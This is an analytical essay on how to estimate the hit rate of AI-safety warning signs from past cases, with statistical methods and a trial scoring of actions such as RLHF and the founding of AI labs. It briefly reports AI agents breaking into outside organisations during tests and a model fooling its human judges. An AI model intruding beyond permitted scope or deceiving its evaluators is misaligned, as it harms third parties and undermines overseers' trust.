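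MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that researchers were already split over OpenAI's decision to delay the full release. Some considered it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. CSET adds that many machine learning researchers objected because the delay made it harder to replicate and check OpenAI's work.

GPT-2 is only one case, and it was a new AI model rather than alignment research, so it is weak evidence of how often people wrongly withhold alignment research. The monitoring also covered only misuse, not whether publishing GPT-2 helped other companies build stronger models, which is the harm that worries most people who withhold alignment ideas. Still, the releases gave OpenAI evidence about misuse that it would not have had if it had kept the model secret. A researcher could do the same by publishing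 a partial result and seeing who uses it, as long as the partial result is less dangerous than the whole.

### Safety research inside companies

AI companies have since become more secretive, often for commercial reasons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates the change at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, when they began turning their research into products. A former OpenAI employee remembered a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a paper would look and rarely about whether it was right. People avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved, and work that was never started is even harder to count than work that was withheld.

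This kind of withholding biases the public record toward good news about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on harm to the economy, and that at least two of its economics researchers had left partly out of frustration. These accounts come mainly from former or anonymous staff. If they are accurate, outsiders who rely on published work will underestimate the danger, whereas a group that withholds ideas because they seem dangerous may overestimate it.

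Publishing doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. Transformer describes complaints from academics that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, even though many of the newcomers publish openly. They tend to post on forums that other alignment researchers read and skip the conferences where somebody might recognise the method. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended this as faster, saying that even the quickest conferences take about three months. So some of the duplicated work that the former Conjecture researcher blamed on secrecy may instead come from alignment researchers sharing their work mostly with each other.

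A company can let outsiders check its work without publishing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR for the investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports him saying that the company told him, without giving details, that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also pointed to its published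 research on monitoring AI systems and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not disclosed what the three shared. The researchers fear that the firings will discourage their former colleagues from working with outside safety groups. If that happens, OpenAI would lose some of the people best placed to notice when it overestimates or underestimates a danger.

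Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes a more open arrangement at Anthropic, which agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic excluded a few categories of information that it considered especially likely to leak, including its models' architectures. Withholding these is reasonable because a leaked architecture could directly help a competitor. But the fired OpenAI researchers had been worried about new architectures that might make AI systems both more capable and harder to monitor, and METR would still have to rely on what Anthropic chose to tell it about those.

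## How to estimate a warning sign's hit rate from past cases

Critics accuse both environmental regulators and people who use warning signs in AI safety of being so cautious that they guard against dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases in which someone had made this complaint about regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. In their study, a regulator's measure corresponds to a flag, and a false alarm is a measure against something that turns out not to pose the suspected risk. Anyone testing the AI warning signs on past actions can learn from the study's method, including its mistakes.

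### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, covered only dangers that regulators had been too slow to act on. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner returned to the question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's 2013 volume, using the same 88 cases.

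A case had to meet two conditions to count as a regulatory false positive. First, regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. A decision to study the danger further did not count as a measure. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Hansen and colleagues searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Most of the cases came from four works. For each case, the researchers looked first for a scientific review by an international body such as the World Health Organization, then a national review, and finally individual journal articles. They sorted the cases into six categories.

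| Category | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain | 28 |
| The jury is still out | The hazard or the exposure is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but regulators took no action | The MMR vaccine and autism | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The complaint ignores other harms from the same activity | Nuclear power | 7 |
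| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk may create another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False positive | The case meets both conditions | Saccharin | 4 |

The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. The mechanism later appeared to be irrelevant to humans. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest, so it decided that the country should plant more corn. The disease came back but did far less damage than the year before. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and was slow to approve other irradiated foods, which later reviews found safe to eat.

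The swine flu programme of 1976 did more harm than the other three. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the Spanish flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never arrived, so the programme was a response to a false alarm about flu. It was also a sign reversal, because a measure meant to save lives probably caused a few deaths.

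Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, because much of the science at the time suggested that the flu would return, and it could have killed millions. An action can backfire even when the decision to take it was sensible. A test of warning signs has to record the effect of each action, regardless of whether anyone was to blame.

### Uncertain risks labelled as real

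Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called it "an excellent idea" to check how often precaution is mistaken, but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had decided which risks were real. He accused them of treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and of treating disputed links between an exposure and a disease as known causes. For dioxin, he said, they had taken an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger was real. They had also faulted a company for contaminating its own product, which does not show that the contamination could hurt anyone. Under criteria like these, even a nonexistent risk could count as "real", and Cox thought this might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

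The definition of a false positive also makes false positives hard to find. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that a regulated chemical is harmless. The regulation is more likely than not to be a false alarm, but 60% is below the 67% threshold, so the case counts as "the jury is still out". Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they remain confident that false alarms are few.

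That confidence seems too strong, given how many cases they left undecided. If we leave out the 11 unregulated alarms and assume that regulators acted in the other 77 cases, the share of false alarms ranges from 4 in 77 (5%), if all the undecided risks are real, to 36 in 77 (47%), if none are. Cox would put the upper figure even higher, because he also doubts some of the risks classed as real.

### Why four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

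Even a perfect classification of the 88 cases would not give a false-alarm rate. That rate is the share of all harmless activities that were wrongly flagged as harmful, and a list of complaints about over-regulation includes hardly any of the many harmless activities that regulators rightly left alone.

The 88 cases come closer to measuring precision, the share of flags that are correct, but they are a poor sample for that as well. People complain about the measures that look least justified, so false alarms could be more common among the 88 than among precautionary measures in general. But people can complain only about what they notice, so the 88 could also miss false alarms, such as when a firm quietly drops a harmless product because it expects a ban. It is unclear which effect is bigger.

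Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the dangers that regulators missed. But the two kinds of case came from different searches. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume collected false negatives, while Hansen and Tickner's later study looked for precautions that somebody considered excessive. The difference in the number of cases therefore reflects how the searches were done more than how often regulators made each kind of error.

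### Choosing which actions to test

Scoring every case correctly doesn't fix a badly chosen sample. Wiener, Swedlow and Hammitt argue that anyone describing a forest must examine a representative sample of its trees. They were writing about regulation, where striking anecdotes are easy to find for either side. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes a comparison of 100 risks by Wiener and colleagues, which found that neither the European Union nor the United States was consistently more cautious.

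Garnett and Parsons found their 15 cases by searching the EU's legal database, which is better than relying on complaints because a database also contains decisions that nobody objected to. But they chose cases from the results to suit their theoretical questions. That is reasonable for studying how officials interpret a principle, but it wouldn't give a reliable rate.

For AI safety, researchers could list every grant that certain funders made in a given period, every paper that certain organisations published and every policy proposal they formally submitted. They could then draw a random sample of actions from this list. They should fix and publish the sample before anyone looks at outcomes, so that nobody can drop an awkward case later. Most of these actions will be obscure, such as a workshop that few people remember or a paper with a dozen citations. They belong in the sample because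 planners will apply the warning signs to similar actions.

The list should also include decisions to hold back, such as withholding a paper or closing a programme, because a warning sign is meant to prompt such decisions and they can also do harm. Any list will still miss ideas that researchers abandoned in private because of a flag, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

The actions also need to be old enough to judge. Mazur studied health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he used old cases because opinions about many of them had changed since Edward Lawless published them in a 1977 collection. AI safety researchers can't wait that long, but requiring every action to be at least five years old would exclude those whose effects have barely begun.

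Mazur's study is a closer model for AI safety than the 88 complaints. He took 31 public controversies chosen by somebody else, judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, and compared the early features of the two groups. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than warnings from government agents or citizens' groups. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be valid than others. He could check whether a feature distinguished true warnings from false ones because his sample included both, unlike a list of disasters. But the sample contains only controversies, so we may not learn much from it about warnings that attracted little attention.

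### Applying the signs without knowing the outcome

The people who apply the warning signs should work only from documents written before the action, such as the grant proposal or the draft paper. They also need the exact wording of each sign before they start. "Could this research speed up AI development?" and "Is this research likely to speed up AI development by at least a month?" would flag very different numbers of actions, so testing one gives little information about the other.

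These raters should not know how the action turned out. That is easy to arrange for an obscure workshop but almost impossible for something as well known as RLHF. Raters from outside the field would recognise fewer actions. The researchers could also ask each rater afterwards which actions they recognised and report the results for those actions separately.

Two or more raters should score each action independently. Suppose two raters each flag 16 of 20 actions, and they agree on 16 of the 20. An agreement of 80% sounds good. But if each rater had flagged 80% of the actions at random, they would both flag an action 64% of the time and both clear it 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% anyway. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

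(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so these raters don't agree very well. A broad sign can have high raw agreement simply because every rater flags almost every case. If kappa is low, the sign's wording needs revision before its hit rate is meaningful.

### Labelling outcomes as probabilities

A different group of people should judge whether each action reversed, without knowing which signs flagged it. They have to estimate R₀, the level of risk without the action, and they will often be unsure. Forcing them to answer yes or no would repeat the problem with the 88 cases, where the result depends heavily on how the uncertain ones are counted. Even old cases can stay disputed. In 1959 Americans worried that a herbicide on cranberries caused cancer. Resources calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list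 it among the cases that are still undecided.

Each judge can instead give a probability q that the action reversed. An action with a q of 0.4 then counts as 0.4 of a reversal and 0.6 of a non-reversal. The hit rate is the sum of q over the flagged actions, divided by the sum of q over all actions. The false-alarm rate is the same calculation with 1 − q in place of q.

Suppose judges give four actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 of being reversals, and the sign flags all but the third. The hit rate is 1.4/1.7, or 82%, and the false-alarm rate is 1.6/2.3, or 70%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. In this example, rounding each probability to yes or no would make the sign look better by hiding the judges' doubts. Only the first action would count as a reversal, so the hit rate would be 100%, the false-alarm rate 67% and the likelihood ratio 1.5.

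When judges estimate the probability that each action backfired, a likelihood ratio near 1 may mean that the sign is useless or that the judges know too little. If they have no idea what happened and give every action a probability of 25%, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate will both equal the share of actions that the sign flags, so the likelihood ratio will be 1 however good the sign is. Researchers should publish the individual probabilities so that readers can see whether the judges distinguished between actions.

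Random mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose 25 of 100 actions reversed, and a sign flags 20 of those 25 and 15 of the other 75, giving it a likelihood ratio of 4. If the judges mislabel a fifth of each group, regardless of the flags, they will record 35 reversals, of which the sign flagged 19, and 65 non-reversals, of which it flagged 16. The apparent likelihood ratio falls to 2.2, making the sign look weaker than it is.

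### A hypothetical table of 20 actions

Suppose researchers follow all of this and the outcomes are unusually clear. They score one warning sign on 20 actions, of which five reversed.

| | Reversed | Did not reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

These counts match the earlier example of a useless sign. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 80%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the precision equals the 25% base rate.

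A warning sign with a precision of 25% can be useful. According to *False alarms and close calls*, only about one in four American tornado warnings in 2003 proved correct. (Forecasters call the share that proved wrong the "false alarm rate", which is one minus precision.) But the chance of a tornado in any particular place on an ordinary day is tiny, so a warning that comes true a quarter of the time is worth heeding. In the table, a quarter of the actions reverse with or without a flag, so the flag doesn't help predict which ones will.

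The table looks like a clear verdict against the sign, but 20 actions are too few for one. The usual textbook margin of error for 4 out of 5 gives a range from 45% to 115%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better with small numbers. For an observed share s among n cases, its 95% limits are

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the hit rate, s is 0.8 and n is 5, which gives an interval from 38% to 96%, so the sign might catch nearly every reversal or fewer than half of them. For the false-alarm rate, s is also 0.8 but n is 15, so the interval is narrower, from 55% to 93%.

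The likelihood ratio is also uncertain. A standard approximation gives it a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.7. With a base rate of 25%, that interval puts the chance of a reversal after a flag between 17% and 36%. The results are even less informative about unflagged actions, because there are only four of them.

Twenty actions are enough to identify an excellent warning sign, but not to tell a moderately useful one from a useless one. If a sign had flagged all five reversals and none of the 15 other actions, its hit rate would be at least 57% and its false-alarm rate at most 20%, according to the same intervals.

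### How many cases are enough

Suppose a sign really has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Its likelihood ratio is 1.6, which is modest but would help a planner. Researchers want enough cases to have 80% power, meaning that they would detect the difference four times in five at the usual 5% level of significance. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and m for the average of the two, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

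[1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(h(1 − h) + f(1 − f))]² / (h − f)².

The numerator is about 3.46 and the denominator is 0.09, so the answer, rounded up, is 39 reversals and 39 non-reversals. This number depends heavily on the gap between the two rates.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 80% | 50% | 39 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |

If a quarter of actions reverse, a random sample needs about 156 actions to include 39 reversals. But that sample would also include 117 non-reversals, which is more than the test requires, and the extra ones partly make up for a shortage of reversals. A sample of 108 actions, with 27 reversals and 81 non-reversals, is therefore enough. In a sample of 20 with five reversals, Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, would detect the difference only about 11% of the time.

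Researchers could save effort by choosing 39 known reversals and 39 known non-reversals, which would be enough to estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But half the sample would be reversals by design, so it could not show the base rate, and the precision in the sample would be much too high. Choosing cases by outcome could also tempt researchers to pick the famous ones.

Finding 108 AI safety actions would be easy, since the field produces far more papers and grants than that. Judging what would have happened without each one would take much longer. The judges will give probabilities, so many actions will count only partly towards either group, and more than 108 will be needed.

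### Errors that more cases do not fix

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once you know what happened. A rater who knows that a project ended badly will find the warning sign in its founding documents more easily, and may excuse the same feature in a project that ended well. This pushes the hit rate up and the false-alarm rate down. In the table of 20, suppose raters who know the outcomes also flag the fifth reversal, and decide that the sign doesn't apply to four of the 12 false alarms. The hit rate becomes 100% and the false-alarm rate 53%. These five changed judgements make a useless sign appear to have a likelihood ratio of 1.9. People who label the outcomes can make the opposite mistake, finding harm more plausible because they know that the sign applied. This also makes the sign look better than it is, so the two groups should work separately.

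Survivorship bias is harder to correct because it depends on which cases are missing. Suppose people remember the 20 actions but have forgotten 45 smaller ones. The sign flags four of the 40 forgotten actions that did no harm and none of the five that backfired.

| | Remembered actions only | All 65 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 29% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.0 | 1.4 |
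| Base rate | 25% | 15% |
| Precision | 25% | 20% |

Both rates are too high because people remember large public actions better than small quiet ones, and a broad sign flags the large ones more often. The likelihood ratio from remembered cases was too low in this example, but if the sign had also missed another five forgotten reversals, the true ratio would be 0.9 and the remembered cases would have given a slightly higher one. A random sample from a complete list of past actions removes most of this bias. Some remains because an action that helped to cause human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so the list may understate how often reversals happen and how bad they can be.

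A warning sign will flag any failure that inspired it, so counting that failure inflates the hit rate. Suppose two of the four reversals a sign caught had inspired it. Without those two, the hit rate is 2 of 3, or 67%, with an interval from 21% to 94%. Searching many past cases for patterns creates the same problem on a larger scale. One project listed in Grantome, a database of research grants, would judge more than 40 old health warnings with hindsight, look for hallmarks of the true ones and use those to evaluate new warnings. If researchers try 20 unrelated features that predict nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Any hallmark they find needs to be tested on cases that weren't used in the search. For the AI warning signs, the simplest way is to use only actions that began after the sign was published, though few of those will be old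 enough to judge.

Linked cases make the results look more certain than they are. If a grant helps to found a company and the company then publishes a new training method, harm from the method may count as a reversal for the grant, the company and the paper. A sign that flags all three appears to have three hits, although it has caught one chain of events. Counting the chain three times can push the estimate up or down, depending on whether the sign flags it. If 20 actions fall into five chains of four, and results within each chain have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as eight independent actions. With the same clustering, the 39 cases needed in each group of the test would become roughly 98. Researchers can reduce this problem by sampling one action from each chain or by treating the whole chain as one case.

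## A trial scoring of past AI safety actions

The percentages below only illustrate what such a test would look like. They don't show how good the six warning signs are. The sample is ten hand-picked, well-known actions, some of which belong to the same chain of events. One scorer both applied the signs and judged the outcomes, already knowing how each action turned out.

People have argued about eight of the actions, and the other two are controls that drew little worry. A sign counts only if descriptions from the time show the feature itself, not just speculation about what somebody might do later.

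Whether an action backfired depends partly on values, so each outcome gets two labels, one under a speed-averse view and one under a speed-neutral view. Accidents, misuse, false reassurance and lost safety research count as harms under both views, but faster AI progress counts as a serious harm only under the speed-averse view. An action stays unlabelled if the evidence doesn't clearly favour either answer.

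### Two laboratories

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit to make AI safer. Five signs applied. OpenAI planned to do advanced AI research and publish it, so the work would add to capabilities, anyone could use it and nobody could take it back. OpenAI also relied on donors, and on its leaders keeping to the mission for years. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 post, warned that a credible rival would make DeepMind hurry and that open publication would help less careful developers. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* reports Musk's admission in July 2026 that founding OpenAI had accelerated the race. But he also thinks every path now leads to faster AI, in which case much of the acceleration might have happened anyway. The founding counts as a reversal on the speed-averse view but not on the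 speed-neutral view, because OpenAI also paid for a good deal of alignment research.

Several of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021 to develop "large-scale AI systems" (Anthropic, 2021). The three signs that applied were capability spillover, dependence on investors, and reliance on the founders to keep putting safety first. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion of the departures, people worried about safety at OpenAI, and nobody objected to the new company. *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* later warned that releasing Anthropic's chatbot would speed up an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) quotes a departing researcher who said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said their theory was that no rival would act as responsibly. In September 2026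 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Ingham (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. The labels are the same as for OpenAI and are equally open to dispute.

### Human feedback

Four signs applied to RLHF when OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published it in 2017. It let AI systems learn tasks that were hard to specify, it could train a system towards whatever the raters wanted, nobody could withdraw it, and it could create false security. The robot hand that fooled its judges came from the original paper, as *Compendium of problems with RLHF* points out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says he spent about two years before 2023 arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI. He guessed that it had brought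 powerful AI forward by a few days, and thought the benefits to alignment research were larger. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. RLHF counts as a reversal under the speed-averse label below, which follows Habryka, but not under the speed-neutral label, although the *Compendium*'s complaint that RLHF rewards deception would still count there.

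### Withholding and publishing

On a strict reading, MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy had three signs: later control, dependence on funders and false security. Soares admitted several drawbacks when he announced it, but did not predict that it would increase the risk. The private programme failed, and Kwa and his teammates disagreed about how much secrecy hurt a later project. The policy stays unlabelled on both the speed-averse and speed-neutral views. On the speed-averse view, it may have kept a dangerous idea out of circulation or may have protected nothing. On the speed-neutral view, most of that possible benefit disappears, which leaves the lost feedback to weigh against the freer thinking Soares described.

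OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 had three warning signs. It gave other people a capable model to build on, OpenAI expected some of them to misuse it, and nobody could recall the weights. Critics at the time objected mainly to the delay. OpenAI's monitoring found no strong evidence of misuse, but could have missed some. Compared with releasing the full model at once, which is the natural alternative, staging may have prevented a little misuse and delayed researchers by a few months. Neither effect would make it a reversal. An immediate release would have had the same three signs, so a rater who also scored the signs against that alternative would give the staging none of them. Raters therefore need to know which comparison to use.

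Many interpretability researchers publish their results openly. Two signs applied, because nobody can take back a published paper, and some papers explain the mechanisms behind useful abilities, which is why Soares wanted some findings kept secret. There is at least one small example of spillover. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an alternative to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and tested it partly on a task from interpretability research, which checks whether a model can continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The design did not replace the transformer. Someone worried about publication could fairly reply that companies rarely reveal where their ideas come from. The known spillover is still too small to call open publication a reversal on either view.

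### A pledge and some tests

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Three warning signs applied: future leaders had to keep the pledge, investors had to tolerate it, and outsiders might rely on it too much. Siméon Campos warned in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that such policies were too vague and could mislead policymakers. Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, had defended them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) because a pause with clear conditions seemed more achievable than an open-ended one. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The pledge counts as a sign reversal only if it increased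 the risk by leading people to take fewer precautions, for example by putting off a law. Nobody has shown that it did, so it stays unlabelled on both views.

Two signs applied to tests of dangerous capabilities by outside groups such as METR, because the groups depend on funders and a good result can reassure people too much. Critics have also worried about capability spillover from the tests. In 2026, models reached real organisations during tests. MyJoyOnline reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Common Dreams describes the OpenAI test as internal, so that incident is weak evidence about outside testers. Some observers praised OpenAI for disclosing it, but David Krueger,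 who founded the advocacy group Evitable, said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk". The tests did direct harm, but they also revealed a danger that might have appeared later in a worse form. They stay unlabelled on both views.

### Two controls

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described practical research problems, such as how to stop an AI system from gaming its reward. Only irreversibility applied, because nobody can take back a published paper. Even *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cited it as genuine safety work. It does not count as a reversal on either view, but it is an imperfect control. Amodei and Christiano were among its authors, and Anthropic listed it in 2021 among the team's earlier work, so someone who thinks founding Anthropic did great harm could trace some of that harm to the paper.

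The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects reports of harm from AI systems so that developers can avoid repeating mistakes. The only heuristic that applied was dependence on funders. No prominent critic seems to have warned that the database would increase the risk, and nobody seems to claim now that it did. There is also little evidence that it reduced the risk. But an action with no effect is not a reversal, so "not a reversal" is probably the safest of the ten labels here.

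### What the labels give

| Action | Signs that applied | Warning at the time | Speed-averse view | Speed-neutral view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI | 5: spillover, control, funders, co-opting, irreversibility | yes | reversed | did not reverse |
| RLHF | 4: spillover, co-opting, irreversibility, false security | yes, before ChatGPT | reversed | did not reverse |
| MIRI's nondisclosure | 3: control, funders, false security | costs only | unlabelled | unlabelled |
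| GPT-2's staged release | 3: spillover, co-opting, irreversibility | yes, mainly about the delay | did not reverse | did not reverse |
| Founding of Anthropic | 3: spillover, control, funders | none found at the founding | reversed | did not reverse |
| Open interpretability research | 2: spillover, irreversibility | yes | did not reverse | did not reverse |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | 3: control, funders, false security | yes | unlabelled | unlabelled |
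| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 2: funders, false security | yes | unlabelled | unlabelled |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 1: irreversibility | none found | did not reverse | did not reverse |
| AI Incident Database | 1: funders | none found | did not reverse | did not reverse |

Every action, including both controls, has at least one sign, so a planner who treated any sign as a flag would flag all ten. A planner who required three signs, the threshold from the earlier invented example, would flag six. The rates below use only the seven labelled actions.

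| Rule and view | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign, speed-averse | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (4 of 4) | 43% (3 of 7) |
| Any sign, speed-neutral | undefined (0 of 0) | 100% (7 of 7) | 0% (0 of 7) |
| At least three signs, speed-averse | 100% (3 of 3) | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) |
| At least three signs, speed-neutral | undefined (0 of 0) | 57% (4 of 7) | 0% (0 of 4) |

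A planner learns nothing from flagging on any sign, on either view. The three-sign rule flags the same actions on both views, but its precision is 75% if speeding up AI counts as a harm and zero if it doesn't. Only the labels for OpenAI, RLHF and Anthropic change, because the main complaint about each is that it sped up AI. These three are the rule's only hits, and they all become false alarms if speed isn't a harm.

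Under the speed-neutral view, the three-sign rule has no hit rate because none of the labelled actions reversed. A single new label would change that. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* describes how the release of ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release products. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, worries that these products appear before anyone fully understands how they behave. She is objecting to carelessness, which the speed-neutral view does count. If the carelessness were serious enough to make the founding of OpenAI a reversal, the rule's hit rate would become 100% and its precision 25%.

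Even the good result on the speed-averse view could easily be luck. The 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 100% for the hit rate and 5% to 70% for the false-alarm rate. Assigning four flags at random among the seven labelled actions would flag all three reversals 11% of the time. The three hits are also closely linked, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and some of them had worked on RLHF there. Counting the three as one hit reduces the precision from 75% to 50%.

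The result is also partly circular. Capability spillover flags all three reversals, but the speed-averse view labels them as reversals largely because of spillover. This sign also flags two of the four labelled actions that did no harm. Irreversibility does worst, flagging two of the three reversals and three of the four other actions. Reliance on later control looks best, flagging two of the three reversals and none of the other four. However, it also applies to MIRI's policy and the pause pledge, and if neither of those reversed, its precision would fall from 100% to 50%.

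Warnings from people at the time did not predict reversals much better. Somebody warned about two of the three speed-averse reversals and two of the four actions that did not reverse. This comparison makes the warnings look more predictive than they were, because two of those four actions were controls, chosen because they had drawn little worry. The other two had both drawn warnings.

The warning about OpenAI also gets more credit than it deserves. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* predicted that OpenAI would start an arms race if its research was relevant to superintelligence, and would otherwise draw money, attention and talent away from long-run alignment work. The post called the second case more likely, but under the speed-averse label, it counts as a hit because of the first.

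The labels for both companies depend heavily on who, if anyone, would have taken their place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical AI company adds 10 units of risk and Anthropic adds 7. Founding Anthropic then increased risk by 7 units if it only added to the existing companies, but reduced risk by 3 if a typical rival would otherwise have grown just as large in its place. So people who agree that Anthropic is the most careful company in the race, and that faster AI is a serious harm, can still disagree about whether founding it backfired.

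### Days or months

RLHF's reversal label is the most doubtful of the three because it depends on how much RLHF sped up AI progress, which nobody can measure. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He also estimated the speed-up at a few days, which is consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

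Habryka treated ChatGPT as equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% given total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that such an increase was plausible, and thought it could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Christiano's overall estimate for releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka arrived at 8 to 16 weeks because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general intelligence than most AI investment does, making it three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

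They disagreed even more about how much of this was due to RLHF. If Habryka is right that RLHF deserves at least half the credit, it accounts for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it simply to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. If RLHF's share were only a tenth (an invented figure), his one to four weeks would shrink to between one and three days. Habryka's figure is roughly 20 times as large.

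Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, looked like a natural experiment on how much RLHF mattered. Habryka thought that Microsoft had spent a few months training it with the next best alternative to RLHF and that the result was commercially unviable, which suggested that RLHF had mattered a lot. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while two earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Christiano preferred to compare two versions of GPT-3, one with RLHF and one without, and had seen only modest differences between them, though the RLHF version may also have had different training data. Other commenters doubted that ordinary tests would show how well a model resists people trying to make it misbehave, which may matter more to a company that wants to sell it.

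Someone else would probably have developed RLHF eventually. One critic claimed that if others would have done it anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, the work was harmful because of its spillover. Christiano rejected both points, arguing that doing something sooner or better still has an effect, and that if the work did speed up AI, the harm has to be weighed against the benefit before calling the total negative.

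Christiano also argued that a speed-up in 2018 did less harm than one of the same length would do later. Little safety research was being done then, so a lost week made little difference, and he expects most useful safety work to come when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. Avoiding RLHF would also have hidden what language models could do, which might have led to a more abrupt rise in investment once people found out. A sceptic in the discussion replied that this assumes people would then rush ahead, though they could decide not to.

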